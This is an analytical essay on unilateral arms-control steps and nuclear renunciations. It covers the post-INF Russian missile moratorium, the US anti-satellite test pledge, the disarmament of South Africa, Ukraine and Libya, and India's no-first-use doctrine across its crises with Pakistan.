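The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In February 2019 the United States announced it would withdraw, saying Russia had broken the treaty with the 9M729 cruise missile. The next day Russia said it would not deploy missiles of these ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. This was a looser promise than Gorbachev's or Bush's, since it depended on American restraint.

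Liang (2025) explains in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* that NATO rejected the offer almost immediately because it believed Russia was already breaking its own moratorium. American officials had told allies that Russia had four battalions equipped with the 9M729, and later analysis by the Federation of American Scientists suggested there might be a fifth. Dmitry Stefanovich, writing in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, maintains that Russia made no deployments "of any meaningful scale" before the middle of 2025. His claim is hard to reconcile with four or five battalions, unless one accepts the Russian position that the missile was legal.

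In October 2020 President Vladimir Putin made the offer more specific by suggesting that NATO inspect Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to check that it held no 9M729 missiles. In return, Russia would inspect American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland to check that they couldn't launch offensive missiles. The United States showed some interest in negotiating limits in early 2022, but it broke off the talks when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

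Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. The Moscow Times' *Russia Ends Voluntary Ban on Intermediate-Range Missile Deployments* (2025) quotes the foreign ministry's complaint that it had "directly called upon NATO countries to declare a reciprocal moratorium." The ministry cited American deployments of Typhon, a new launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, for exercises in the Philippines and Australia. Russia had promised restraint region by region, so exercises in the Pacific were a weak reason to end it in Europe, where the ministry had less evidence to cite. Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025) reports that the United States announced "episodic deployments" of long-range weapons in Germany in 2024, but a year later Washington was still reviewing the plan. The US Navy had also taken a container launcher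 to a Danish island for an exercise in 2023, but it had not fired a Tomahawk from such a launcher by the time the moratorium ended.

Russia lost little through the moratorium. In November 2024, while it was still in force, Russian forces fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. Three days before the moratorium ended, Putin announced that serial production of the missile had begun, and by the end of 2025 Russia had stationed it in Belarus. Stefanovich thinks the moratorium somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. That is possible, but American missiles of this kind were also still in development for much of the period. NATO governments perhaps lost a chance to inspect Kaliningrad, but they would have learned nothing there about missiles elsewhere in Russia.

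### The pledge not to destroy satellites

On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which climb from the Earth's surface and destroy satellites passing overhead. No other country had made such a commitment, and debris from these tests can stay in orbit for decades and endanger other satellites (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022), countries had by then carried out 16 destructive anti-satellite tests of all kinds since 1968, creating more than 6,300 pieces of debris. A single Chinese test in 2007 produced over 3,500 trackable pieces, more than 2,500 of which were still in orbit 18 years later.

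The United States gave up very little by pledging not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests. It had already destroyed a satellite with an air-launched missile in 1985, and the pledge did not require it to scrap any weapon or stop tests that create no debris. It also relies heavily on satellites, so it had more to fear from debris than most countries. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* says that the Defense Department strongly supported the pledge.

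Other countries can also check this promise more easily than the rest of the promises in this section. A destroyed satellite leaves a cloud of fragments that foreign radars can track, so a government can't break the promise secretly.

In May 2022 Canada joined the US moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and five more countries followed by October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). By 2025 the Secure World Foundation counted 37 participating countries besides the United States. But only four countries have tested such missiles against satellites, and three of them, Russia, China and India, have not joined. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution encouraging the same restraint, SpaceNews reports. China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained.

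The countries that joined had therefore mostly promised not to do something they had never done. Their support may still be useful because it makes the next destructive test more embarrassing for whoever carries it out. In another annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Sarah Erickson adds that 54 companies in 17 countries have endorsed the commitment, and that Italy proposed in 2025 that governments consider making it legally binding. Tong Zhao thinks Russia and China opposed the commitment partly because it came from Washington, and suggests that governments outside the rivalry take the lead on such proposals.

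### When rivals reciprocate

Bidgood and Revill compared the 1985 and 1991 cases with Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons to find out when a rival responds in kind. They conclude that a rival is more likely to reciprocate when both states are at a similar stage of military modernization and already trust each other somewhat. They also recommend that the initiating state explain its step privately before announcing it, and choose a step that requires sacrifice and is hard to reverse. The table applies some of these conditions to the four cases here.

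| Step | Weapons programs | Trust | Ease of reversal | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | US building up, Soviets slowing | Low | Easy | US kept testing |
| US nuclear cuts, 1991 | Both finishing a build-up | High | Hard on land, easier at sea | Soviet cuts in eight days |
| Russian missile moratorium, 2019 | Both developing new missiles | Very low | Easy | NATO refused |
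| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | US and rivals had all tested | Very low | Easy | Russia and China refused |

The table fits Bidgood and Revill's conclusions well, but it can't show which condition matters. In 1991 trust was high, both build-ups were ending, Bush phoned Gorbachev before speaking, and the cuts were large. Any one of these might explain the quick reply. Bidgood and Revill say they cannot tell whether the personal approach, the good relationship or the size of the cuts made the difference.

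Private notice looks like the weakest of the explanations. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan a day before going public in 1985, whereas Bush had an American diplomat brief Gorbachev on the morning of his own speech. Bush gave less notice but got a much better answer. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, describes Gorbachev as somewhat cautious but positive when Bush called. A personal explanation may help, but probably only when the two leaders already get on.

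There is not much evidence that irreversibility matters either. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was among the hardest to reverse of the steps in the UNIDIR study, and Soviet officers still called it a hoax. The argument about modernization is more persuasive, because a state that is modernizing its weapons has to give up more to reciprocate. Reagan would have had to interrupt a weapons program to match Gorbachev in 1985, whereas in 1991 both governments had weapons they no longer much wanted, and Gorbachev could save money by copying Bush.

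Bidgood and Revill warn that three American and Soviet cases support only general hypotheses. They expect the nuclear powers to take few matching steps while they are modernizing their arsenals, but think such steps will be more likely once spending levels off.

American and Russian restraint after New START will test that forecast. The treaty, the last one restricting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In September 2025 Russia had offered to keep within its limits for a year after it expired. Stefanovich wrote in March 2026 that both countries still seemed to be observing the limits informally. There was little trust between them and new weapons were on the way, but a few weeks of restraint required almost no sacrifice from either side.

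## South Africa, Ukraine and Libya after giving up nuclear weapons or programs

South Africa, Ukraine and Libya gave up every nuclear weapon or weapons program they had, while the United States and the Soviet Union still had thousands of warheads each after the cuts of 1991. Supporters of disarmament cite South Africa, which no country has attacked since. Opponents cite Ukraine, which Russia invaded, and Libya, whose ruler died in an uprising that NATO supported from the air.

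Only South Africa acted fully unilaterally. It destroyed its bombs in secret and without conditions, though its leaders expected to benefit later. Ukraine bargained for about two years and received money, reactor fuel and written promises about its borders. Libya made a deal with the United States and Britain that ended most of its isolation. Russia and the Western powers did not give up their own nuclear weapons in exchange for any of the three renunciations.

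### South Africa's six bombs

By 1989 South Africa had built six of a planned seven nuclear bombs. They were simple devices, designed to fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The program cost less than 680 million rand (about $200 million) over ten years, according to Stumpf (1995), the nuclear official who chaired the committee that dismantled it.

In April 1978 the South African government approved a plan for using nuclear bombs politically. In the first stage, it would neither confirm nor deny having them. If Cuban or other Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory, it would privately tell the United States or another major power about the bombs. If nobody intervened, it would consider announcing them or testing one underground. The plan never went beyond the first stage. The bombs were therefore mainly a way of pressing Western governments for help, which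 South Africa could not otherwise count on because of apartheid.

Officials in Pretoria doubted that this would work. In a September 1988 memorandum, the foreign ministry asked whom the country could use such a weapon against "in the sparsely populated openness of Africa" (van Wyk and Möser 2019, in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*). Uncertainty about the bomb had not stopped sanctions or attacks by the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement fighting white rule. The ministry also warned that revealing the bombs might provoke the superpowers into pre-emptive action. Armscor, the state arms company, still wanted to develop the program further.

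The threat to South Africa receded before its government disarmed. In December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed an agreement under which 50,000 Cuban troops would leave Angola and neighbouring Namibia would become independent. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, and in February 1990 he confirmed the order to dismantle the country's nuclear bombs. Work to dismantle the first one began that July. In July 1991 South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows only five states to have nuclear weapons.

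De Klerk told nobody outside a small circle about South Africa's nuclear deterrent until 24 March 1993. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), he said the deterrent had become "superfluous" and an obstacle to better foreign relations. He revealed it because other governments suspected that South Africa was hiding enriched uranium, and their suspicion was hurting the country's civilian nuclear industry.

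### What South Africa lost

Some scholars think the South African government disarmed because it expected to lose power. Babbage, in *White Elephants*, argues that it wanted to "tie the hands" of a future ANC government. Niel Barnard, then head of national intelligence, later said he had worried about the weapons reaching the ANC, partly because Nelson Mandela was close to Libya's Muammar Gaddafi. Stumpf denied that this was De Klerk's reason. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, used dozens of interviews to test explanations based on security, bureaucratic politics and foreign pressure, and found partial support for each.

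If Babbage is right, De Klerk gave up a weapon that would have belonged mostly to his successors. They don't seem to have regretted its loss. Mandela's cabinet adopted its own policy against the spread of weapons of mass destruction in August 1994, three months after he took office.

If South Africa had kept its six bombs, it would have had no obvious enemy to deter. It would also have risked continued isolation, and the old government would have had to hand the bombs over during a tense transition. By March 1993 the United States had already lifted its nuclear sanctions. South Africa probably gained by disarming, but its later safety is weak evidence that disarmament is safe, because the danger had largely passed. The dismantling also can't have reassured its neighbours before 1993, since they didn't know about it.

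The secrecy made verification harder. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to work out how much bomb-grade uranium the enrichment plant had made since the 1970s. The operators had not accurately measured the waste, which filled some 270 cylinders and contained more of the fissile isotope, uranium-235, than had gone into the highly enriched product. In September 1993 the IAEA found it reasonable to conclude that South Africa's declaration matched what the plant could have produced.

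### What Ukraine inherited

Ukraine had more than 4,500 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory at the end of 1991, according to *Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a forum on Mariana Budjeryn's book *Inheriting the Bomb*. Russia had removed the short-range ones by May 1992. That left about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers, the third-largest arsenal in the world.

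Ukraine could not launch the nuclear missiles on its territory because only the Russian president had the briefcase and code that activated the launch system. President Leonid Kravchuk asked Ukrainian specialists for a device that could block a launch, but they couldn't build one. Instead, he agreed on a spoken code with the general commanding the missile army in Ukraine, who was to ignore any launch order from Moscow unless Kravchuk gave the code. Kravchuk's veto therefore depended on the general's loyalty. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes an official American history according to which "no one denied" Moscow's authority to launch.

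Ukraine had physical possession of the warheads. Budjeryn originally wrote that Moscow kept control of the central storage sites, but Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, disagreed. She has since accepted, based on a Ukrainian general's memoir, that Ukraine took over the sites in 1992. She doesn't think this changed the calculation much, because an independent deterrent required much more than possession of the warheads.

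| What an independent arsenal needed | What Ukraine had in the early 1990s |
|---|---|
| Missiles | 176, and factories that had helped build 70 percent of Soviet land-based strategic missiles |
| Warheads | Custody of about 1,900, with Russian experts helping to service them |
| Power to launch | None, though reports said Kyiv was working on its own command system |
| Material for new warheads | Uranium mines, but no enrichment or plutonium reprocessing |
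| Money | A shrinking economy that needed foreign loans |

Ukrainian engineers had much of the necessary knowledge, and building the missing facilities would mainly have taken money and time. But Ukraine got no further than a feasibility study for an enrichment plant. Without such a plant, it would eventually have had ageing warheads that it could neither service properly nor replace.

### Mearsheimer's case for keeping the weapons

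In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), the political scientist John Mearsheimer urged Washington to help Ukraine become a nuclear power. He expected Ukraine's relations with Russia to deteriorate and named Crimea as one likely cause. He argued that Russia was about three times as powerful, so Ukraine's army would eventually lose, and that no Western state would give Ukraine a meaningful security guarantee. He concluded that only nuclear weapons could reliably deter Russia.

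Mearsheimer also tried to show that Russia couldn't safely destroy the arsenal in a surprise attack. If Russian forces destroyed every bomber and 90 percent of the missiles, Ukraine would still have 18 missiles carrying 128 warheads. Even if only 13 of those warheads reached Russian cities, the damage would be devastating. This assumes that Ukraine could fire them, and Mearsheimer called the question of control "somewhat murky." He also admitted that Russia would consider a preventive war before the weapons were ready, but he thought it would hold back because it could never be sure that Ukraine couldn't use even one warhead.

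Mearsheimer foresaw the danger from Russia better than the governments that disarmed Ukraine. But he also predicted that Ukraine would keep its nuclear weapons whatever the West did, and within a year Ukraine had agreed to hand them over.

Drawing on archives and interviews in the former Soviet Union, Budjeryn (2022) finds that Ukrainian leaders claimed to own the nuclear weapons on their territory because ownership gave Ukraine a claim to compensation and some protection while it negotiated. Budjeryn concludes that Americans were wrong to see this as a bid to keep a deterrent against Russia. Sinovets and Budjeryn likewise warn against assuming that Ukrainian leaders valued the weapons as American strategists would have. Budjeryn found little fear in Kyiv that Russia would start a major war, and the most outspoken supporter of keeping the weapons seemed more interested in deterring the United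 States. Ukraine also wanted acceptance as a new state, and the NPT had no category for a country that owned nuclear weapons temporarily.

Budjeryn's evidence shows what Ukrainian leaders wanted, but it doesn't establish what would have made Ukraine safest. They could have been sincere about disarming and still have misjudged Russia. Her account weakens Mearsheimer's case mainly by showing how much Ukraine would have had to build, and how few people in its government wanted to build it.

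### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine couldn't fire the warheads, but it could refuse to hand them over, and it used this to bargain. UNITED24 Media's *A Timeline of How Ukraine Gave Up Its Nuclear Arsenal for Peace* says 162 Ukrainian politicians set out 13 conditions in April 1993, including security assurances and payment for the uranium in the warheads. The United States offered more money the following month.

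In January 1994 the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed that Russia would supply reactor fuel to compensate Ukraine for the uranium, and that the United States would pay for destroying the missiles, silos and bombers.

Ukraine joined the NPT in Budapest in December 1994 and signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, the United States and Britain. The other three promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, not to use or threaten force against it, and not to coerce it economically. The English text calls these promises "assurances", while the Ukrainian and Russian texts call them "guarantees" (24 Канал, *Гарантії чи запевнення*, 2026). American officials avoided "guarantees" because it would have implied a duty to fight. The memorandum required no signatory to defend Ukraine and set no penalty for violations.

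The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine for Russia in June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and instigated fighting in the eastern Donbas region, and in February 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent weapons but did not send troops to fight.

### Would keeping the weapons have prevented the war?

A working nuclear arsenal would probably have made Russia much less likely to invade Ukraine in 2014 or 2022. Ukraine never had one, so the realistic alternative to renunciation was to try to create one during the 1990s, against the wishes of both Moscow and Washington.

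Whether Ukraine would have been safer disarming or trying to build a working arsenal depends on how likely the attempt was to succeed and how likely it was to provoke an early Russian attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a non-nuclear Ukraine faced a 30 percent chance of a major Russian attack over thirty years, and a working arsenal would have cut this to 5 percent. Suppose also that the attempt to build one had a 40 percent chance of succeeding, a 40 percent chance of failing quietly and a 20 percent chance of provoking Russia to attack first. The total chance of an attack would then be 2 + 12 + 20, or 34 percent, slightly worse than disarming. If the chance of success were 50 percent and the chance of an early attack only 10 percent, the total would fall to 24.5 percent, and trying would look better.

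Some evidence suggests that an early attack was possible. When Kravchuk suspended the transfer of short-range weapons in 1992, Russian officials warned that the remaining ones might be "destroyed at their current locations". But Russia might well have decided to wait. Ukraine had inherited a large army, and Russia struggled to subdue even Chechnya a few years later.

Trying to keep nuclear weapons would also have done Ukraine serious harm in peacetime. Pifer writes that it would have put at risk Ukraine's partnerships with the United States and NATO, large aid programs, and Western support for cheap loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Poverty alone would not have made the attempt impossible, since North Korea later built bombs with a smaller economy, but it accepted extreme isolation. Budjeryn writes that a Ukraine that had kept part of the arsenal "would not be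 the same country it is today but with nuclear weapons." It might have been poorer, more authoritarian and closer to Russia, or it might have been safer. A nuclear Ukraine would also have created some risk of nuclear war, which would have killed far more people than the present war has.

Keeping the warheads without being able to fire them would have been cheaper. Yurii Kostenko, who led the pro-nuclear group in Ukraine's parliament, thought that even unusable weapons made the country safer. He may have been right for a few years, because Russia couldn't be certain whether Ukrainian engineers had made them usable. But without maintenance or a program to replace them, the weapons would probably not have deterred anyone by 2014.

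### Whether Ukraine sold too cheaply

Ukraine more clearly lost a bargaining asset than a usable deterrent. Russia and the United States badly wanted the warheads, and Ukraine could trade them only once. In return it got compensation, help with dismantling and better relations with the West, but the security promises it received gave it little protection once Russia decided to break them.

In 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky called Ukraine's renunciation of nuclear weapons stupid, illogical and very irresponsible, according to haqqin.az's *Зеленский снова об отказе Украины от ядерного оружия*. He said he would have exchanged the weapons only for something that could stop any attacker. On a British podcast in April 2026, he said the nuclear powers should have offered a security umbrella, perhaps a nuclear one, according to Новини.LIVE's *Це було нечесно* (2026). Censor.NET's *NATO membership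 is least Ukraine should receive in exchange for nuclear weapons* reports that he also called NATO membership "the least Ukraine's leaders should have received".

NATO membership was almost certainly not available in 1994. The Clinton administration didn't expect the Senate to approve a military alliance with a former Soviet republic, and even Mearsheimer thought Ukraine could not get an American guarantee. Holding out longer was also risky. When the Ukrainian parliament attached a long list of conditions to its approval of an arms treaty in November 1993, Washington and Moscow both rejected the approval as invalid. Ukraine might still have obtained something between an alliance and the assurances it received, such as a commitment to supply arms if Russia attacked. That would have helped in 2014, when Western governments were reluctant to send arms.

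Zelensky complains that Russia now attacks Ukrainian targets with strategic bombers that Ukraine gave it. Pifer records that Ukraine handed over some bombers and missiles in exchange for debt relief. It could have scrapped them with American money and still met its nuclear commitments, so this separate sale was not a necessary part of giving up the warheads.

Other Ukrainians still disagree about deterrence. Kostenko, later the minister for nuclear safety, says in LB.ua's *Юрій Костенко* (2026) that the war would not have begun if Ukraine had kept the weapons. General Nazarov, however, says in Укрінформ's *Зберегти ядерний арсенал Україна могла стратегічно, але не економічно* that Ukraine lacked the economic, technical and organisational means to keep the arsenal and was under heavy American and European pressure to give it up.

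### Libya's unfinished program

Libya had much less to give up than South Africa or Ukraine. On 19 December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Gaddafi's government announced that it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. It had bought uranium gas, centrifuges that spin the gas to enrich it, and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. But it had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges, had made no bomb-grade uranium, and was probably years from a weapon.

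In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004, restored full diplomatic relations in 2006 and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Western oil companies returned. No one promised to protect Gaddafi or leave him in power.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and he used the army to suppress them. In March the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and within days the United States, France and Britain, which had welcomed his disarmament, began bombing his forces. The bombing helped rebels overthrow him, and they killed him in October.

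A nuclear-armed Gaddafi might have deterred the bombing, because NATO governments would have had to consider that a ruler with nothing to lose might attack a European city. But he probably would not have had a weapon by 2011 even if he had refused the deal. The Khan network collapsed in early 2004, and Libya had few specialists of its own. Western intelligence agencies already knew about the program and had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. Continuing the program would also have risked a much earlier attack. The United States had just invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq did not have, and Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007.

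A bomb could not have prevented Libya's 2011 uprising, since Gaddafi could hardly have used it on his own cities. He still had some mustard gas that year, and that didn't stop NATO from intervening. In the deal to end his nuclear program, he gave up a small chance of having a bomb when he needed one and got several years of trade and normal diplomacy. He probably lost a bargaining asset too, because a secret program might have given him something to offer Western governments in 2011, though they would have had little reason to trust him.

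### How North Korea uses the example

In March 2011, within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a way of preparing the country for invasion. State media repeated the argument after North Korea's nuclear test in January 2016, adding Saddam Hussein of Iraq as a second ruler who had fallen after losing his nuclear program.

Comparisons with Libya almost prevented a summit between the United States and North Korea in 2018. John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for North Korean disarmament, meaning that North Korea should give up its weapons before receiving rewards. Vice President Mike Pence then warned that North Korea might end up like Libya if it refused a deal. Choe Son Hui, a senior North Korean diplomat, replied that her country was a nuclear power, whereas Libya had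 only installed some equipment and "fiddled around" with it. Trump cancelled the meeting the same day, although it later went ahead.

North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, before the 2011 intervention in Libya, so Libya's example can't explain why it wanted the bomb. The example gave North Korea a convenient reason to refuse disarmament, which it probably would have refused anyway. But the argument has some merit, because Western governments could not credibly promise Gaddafi that they would never support his overthrow, and they can't credibly promise that to Kim Jong Un either. By intervening in 2011, they may have made later disarmament deals harder to reach, a harm to other countries rather than to Libya.

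### What comparisons between countries can show

Researchers who compare states that reversed nuclear programs have mostly asked why those states stopped. Rupal Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020), for example, uses case studies and statistics on national programs, and emphasises the United States' combined use of rewards and threats. This helps to explain Libya's decision, but a study designed to explain why states disarm can't measure whether they were worse off afterwards.

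Budjeryn's article offers a closer comparison for Ukraine, because Belarus and Kazakhstan also inherited Soviet nuclear weapons and gave them up in the same years. Belarus did so without any coercion. Russia has invaded neither country, but in 2008 it invaded Georgia, which had no comparable arsenal to give up. Disarmament alone therefore doesn't explain which neighbours Russia has attacked.

Robin Möser, another contributor to the forum on Budjeryn's book, highlights the book's finding that the willingness of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to disarm depended heavily on their relations with Russia. Ukraine had the worst relations and bargained hardest. The same hostility gave it the most reason to want a deterrent and made it the most likely of the three to be invaded after giving up the weapons.

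## India's no-first-use pledge, 1998 to 2026

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee's government soon promised that India would not use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan, which has the smaller army, made no such promise. Since then the two countries have fought or come close to war six times, so India's pledge has faced far more tests than China's.

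### From the tests to the doctrine of 2003

In August 1999 an official advisory board published a draft doctrine under which India would not be "the first to initiate a nuclear strike". The Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine* reprints the requirement that Indian forces survive a first strike and deliver a "punishing strike" in return. Some board members opposed the pledge, and one called it unenforceable. The government described the draft as illustrative and did not adopt it.

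In December 2002 Pakistan's president, General Pervez Musharraf, boasted that he had prevented an Indian invasion that year by warning India not to expect a conventional war. He later denied that he had meant nuclear weapons, and a diplomat quoted in Frontline's *The nuclear button* explained that unconventional war "could mean anything, including guerilla war." India took the boast as a nuclear threat. According to *India's Counterforce Temptations* (Clary and Narang 2019), it convinced the Indian government that it needed to publish a doctrine threatening certain and massive retaliation.

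The Prime Minister's Office (2003) released a summary of that doctrine on 4 January. Its main commitments were:

- India will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere
- its retaliation "will be massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage"
- only a council chaired by the prime minister can authorise their use
- India will not use nuclear weapons against states that have none
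- it keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack

Two weeks earlier, a later advisory board had reportedly urged the government to drop the pledge. In February a member of parliament asked whether Musharraf's threats had led to a review of no first use. In the reply recorded in the Rajya Sabha's *Review of nuclear defence policy*, the minister only referred to the January statement.

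The exception for biological and chemical attack makes India's pledge weaker than China's. But India has destroyed its own chemical weapons, so without the exception it could not answer a chemical attack with any weapon of mass destruction. Nixon avoided this problem in 1969 by not promising no first use of nuclear weapons. India's exception applies only to a "major" attack, a term the government has never defined.

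### Why Pakistan keeps the option of first use

Pakistan's leaders believe that their conventional forces would lose a long war against India, and they want nuclear weapons to make up the difference, much as NATO did against the Soviet army. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026) describes how this policy developed. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, writes from an Indian point of view, but Pakistani officials describe their policy similarly. In early 2002 Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who oversaw the arsenal, told two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan would use it only "if the very existence of Pakistan as a state is at stake".

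Pakistan has since lowered, or at least blurred, its threshold for using nuclear weapons. After 2002 the Indian army worked on a plan known as Cold Start, in which brigade-sized forces would make quick, shallow attacks into Pakistan before it could mobilise. Indian officials denied adopting the plan. Pakistan nonetheless announced in 2011 that it had tested the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 70 kilometres that it could use against Indian troops near the border. It now calls its policy "full spectrum deterrence", meaning that it has nuclear options for use on the battlefield as well as against cities, and in response to conventional as well as nuclear threats.

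A matching pledge would therefore be a much greater sacrifice for Pakistan than India's pledge is for India. Pakistan would be giving up its main answer to a conventional invasion, so it was never likely to reciprocate.

### The case against the pledge

Indian critics' first argument against the pledge is that it lets Pakistan's generals sponsor terrorist attacks with less fear of the consequences. Militant violence has killed more than 30,000 Indian civilians and security personnel over three decades, by Clary and Narang's count, and India blames most of these deaths on Pakistani support for the militants. If India sends its army to punish an attack, Pakistan can threaten to use a battlefield nuclear weapon. Because India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, the critics argue, Pakistan alone decides whether the war becomes nuclear.

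The threat of massive retaliation doesn't fully solve this problem. Many Indian analysts doubt that a prime minister would kill millions of people in Pakistani cities in response to one small nuclear weapon fired at Indian tanks on Pakistani soil. A smaller nuclear response would be more credible, but it would leave Pakistan with long-range missiles that could then destroy Indian cities.

Some critics conclude that India should be able to destroy Pakistan's missiles before Pakistan launches them. Read literally, the pledge makes India wait until it has suffered a nuclear attack, by which time Pakistan may have fired or moved its missiles. Lieutenant General Balraj Nagal, a former commander of India's nuclear forces, asks how the leaders of a democracy could accept huge casualties if they knew that Pakistan was preparing to launch. In 2016 the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, asked "why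 should I bind myself?" but said he was speaking personally.

### The defenders' reply

In *India and Counterforce*, Rajagopalan (2020) argues that a country that is the strongest in its region and faces no threat to its existence has little need to use nuclear weapons first. India can defeat a Pakistani invasion with conventional forces, and a threat to start a nuclear war over a terrorist attack would be hard to believe. Shivshankar Menon, India's national security adviser until 2014, said in 2016 that he had "not heard a credible scenario" requiring India to use nuclear weapons first. By his account, the government has reviewed the pledge three times since 2003 and each time concluded that it served India's interests.

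Defenders of the pledge also doubt that a disarming strike would work. Clary and Narang, who take the idea seriously, estimate that if India destroyed 90 percent of Pakistan's strategic nuclear weapons, perhaps five missiles would survive. If each carried one warhead and Indian missile defences had a 90 percent chance of stopping each missile, an invented and generous figure, the chance of stopping all five would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. India would still have about a 41 percent chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion, in a war that might not otherwise have become nuclear.

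Even preparing to strike Pakistan's missiles first is dangerous. If Pakistan's generals expected to lose their missiles at the start of a war, they would have a reason to fire them all first. Indian leaders would know this and have a stronger reason to strike even earlier. Reserving the right to strike first might therefore reduce the damage from a Pakistani attack but make an attack more likely, and the added risk could easily outweigh the reduction in damage.

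This is a good answer to the demand for a disarming strike, but it doesn't solve the critics' original problem, which is how India can punish attacks from Pakistan without starting a nuclear war.

### What limited India in six crises

The table lists the six crises since the 1998 tests. The Line of Control is the de facto border in Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim.

| Crisis | What started it | India's military response |
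|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control | Ground assault and air strikes, all on its own side |
| 2001–02 | Gunmen attacked India's parliament | Mobilised its army but did not attack |
| Mumbai, 2008 | Ten gunmen attacked the city for three days | None |
| Uri, 2016 | Militants killed 19 soldiers at an army camp | Commando raids just across the Line of Control |
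| Pulwama, 2019 | A suicide bomber hit a convoy of paramilitary troops | Air strike on an alleged training camp at Balakot, beyond Kashmir |
| Pahalgam, 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 civilians | Strikes on nine sites, then on Pakistani airfields |

India had the same no-first-use policy in 2008, when it took no military action against Pakistan, as in 2025, when it fired cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases, so something other than the policy must explain most of the difference.

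At Kargil the Indian government ordered its aircraft not to cross the Line of Control, although this made it harder to support infantry attacking uphill. On 30 May Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal", and a spokesman then denied that the foreign secretary had meant nuclear weapons. India wanted to keep the war small and win foreign support, and it did both. China advised a return to pre-conflict positions, and President Bill Clinton told Pakistan to withdraw. Sood reports that Indian officials believed their restraint, including the nuclear pledge, had paid political dividends. The pledge may have helped a little, but Pakistan would have had few defenders anyway after sending troops across the line. A right of first use would not have helped India remove soldiers from mountains it claimed as its own.

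The critics' best evidence comes from 2001 and 2002, when nearly a million Indian and Pakistani soldiers faced each other across the border for months and India never attacked. Vajpayee's national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, later said he had been fairly certain Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if Indian forces crossed. Fear of Pakistani first use clearly restrained India, but so did the slowness of its army, whose reserve formations took more than a month to reach their positions, while Pakistan's had less far to travel. The United States, which needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan, also pressed both governments to step back. India spent about 65 billion rupees on the mobilisation and suffered 798 casualties.

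India could not have overcome Pakistan's nuclear threat by dropping its no-first-use pledge. In 2003 it had only an estimated 30 to 40 warheads, and its best imaging satellite could not make out objects smaller than about six metres, so it had little hope of finding mobile missiles. Defence Minister George Fernandes stated the logic of the pledge bluntly: "We could take a strike, survive, and then hit back."

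After the Mumbai attack, some of the officials Sood spoke to thought that Pakistan's first-use policy had deterred India. Others said that India couldn't hit the leaders of Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group responsible, without killing bystanders, and that international pressure on Pakistan was a better option. Clary and Narang emphasise the nuclear danger, which they say stopped Prime Minister Manmohan Singh from ordering even a limited attack. None of these explanations attributes India's restraint to its no-first-use pledge. Some Indians later questioned the pledge, asking how terrorists could attack a country that had nuclear weapons, although nobody had seriously expected those weapons to deter an attack by ten men arriving by boat.

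From 2016 Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government used smaller conventional attacks that it thought Pakistan could tolerate. After the attack at Uri, Indian commandos hit five places near the Line of Control where militants were gathering, and Pakistan avoided having to retaliate by denying that the raids had happened. But in 2019 Pakistan retaliated for the Balakot strike, captured an Indian pilot and publicised a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons. The American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, later claimed that his staff had spent hours persuading each government that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects that Pompeo exaggerated somewhat but thinks American diplomacy was critical in ending the crisis.

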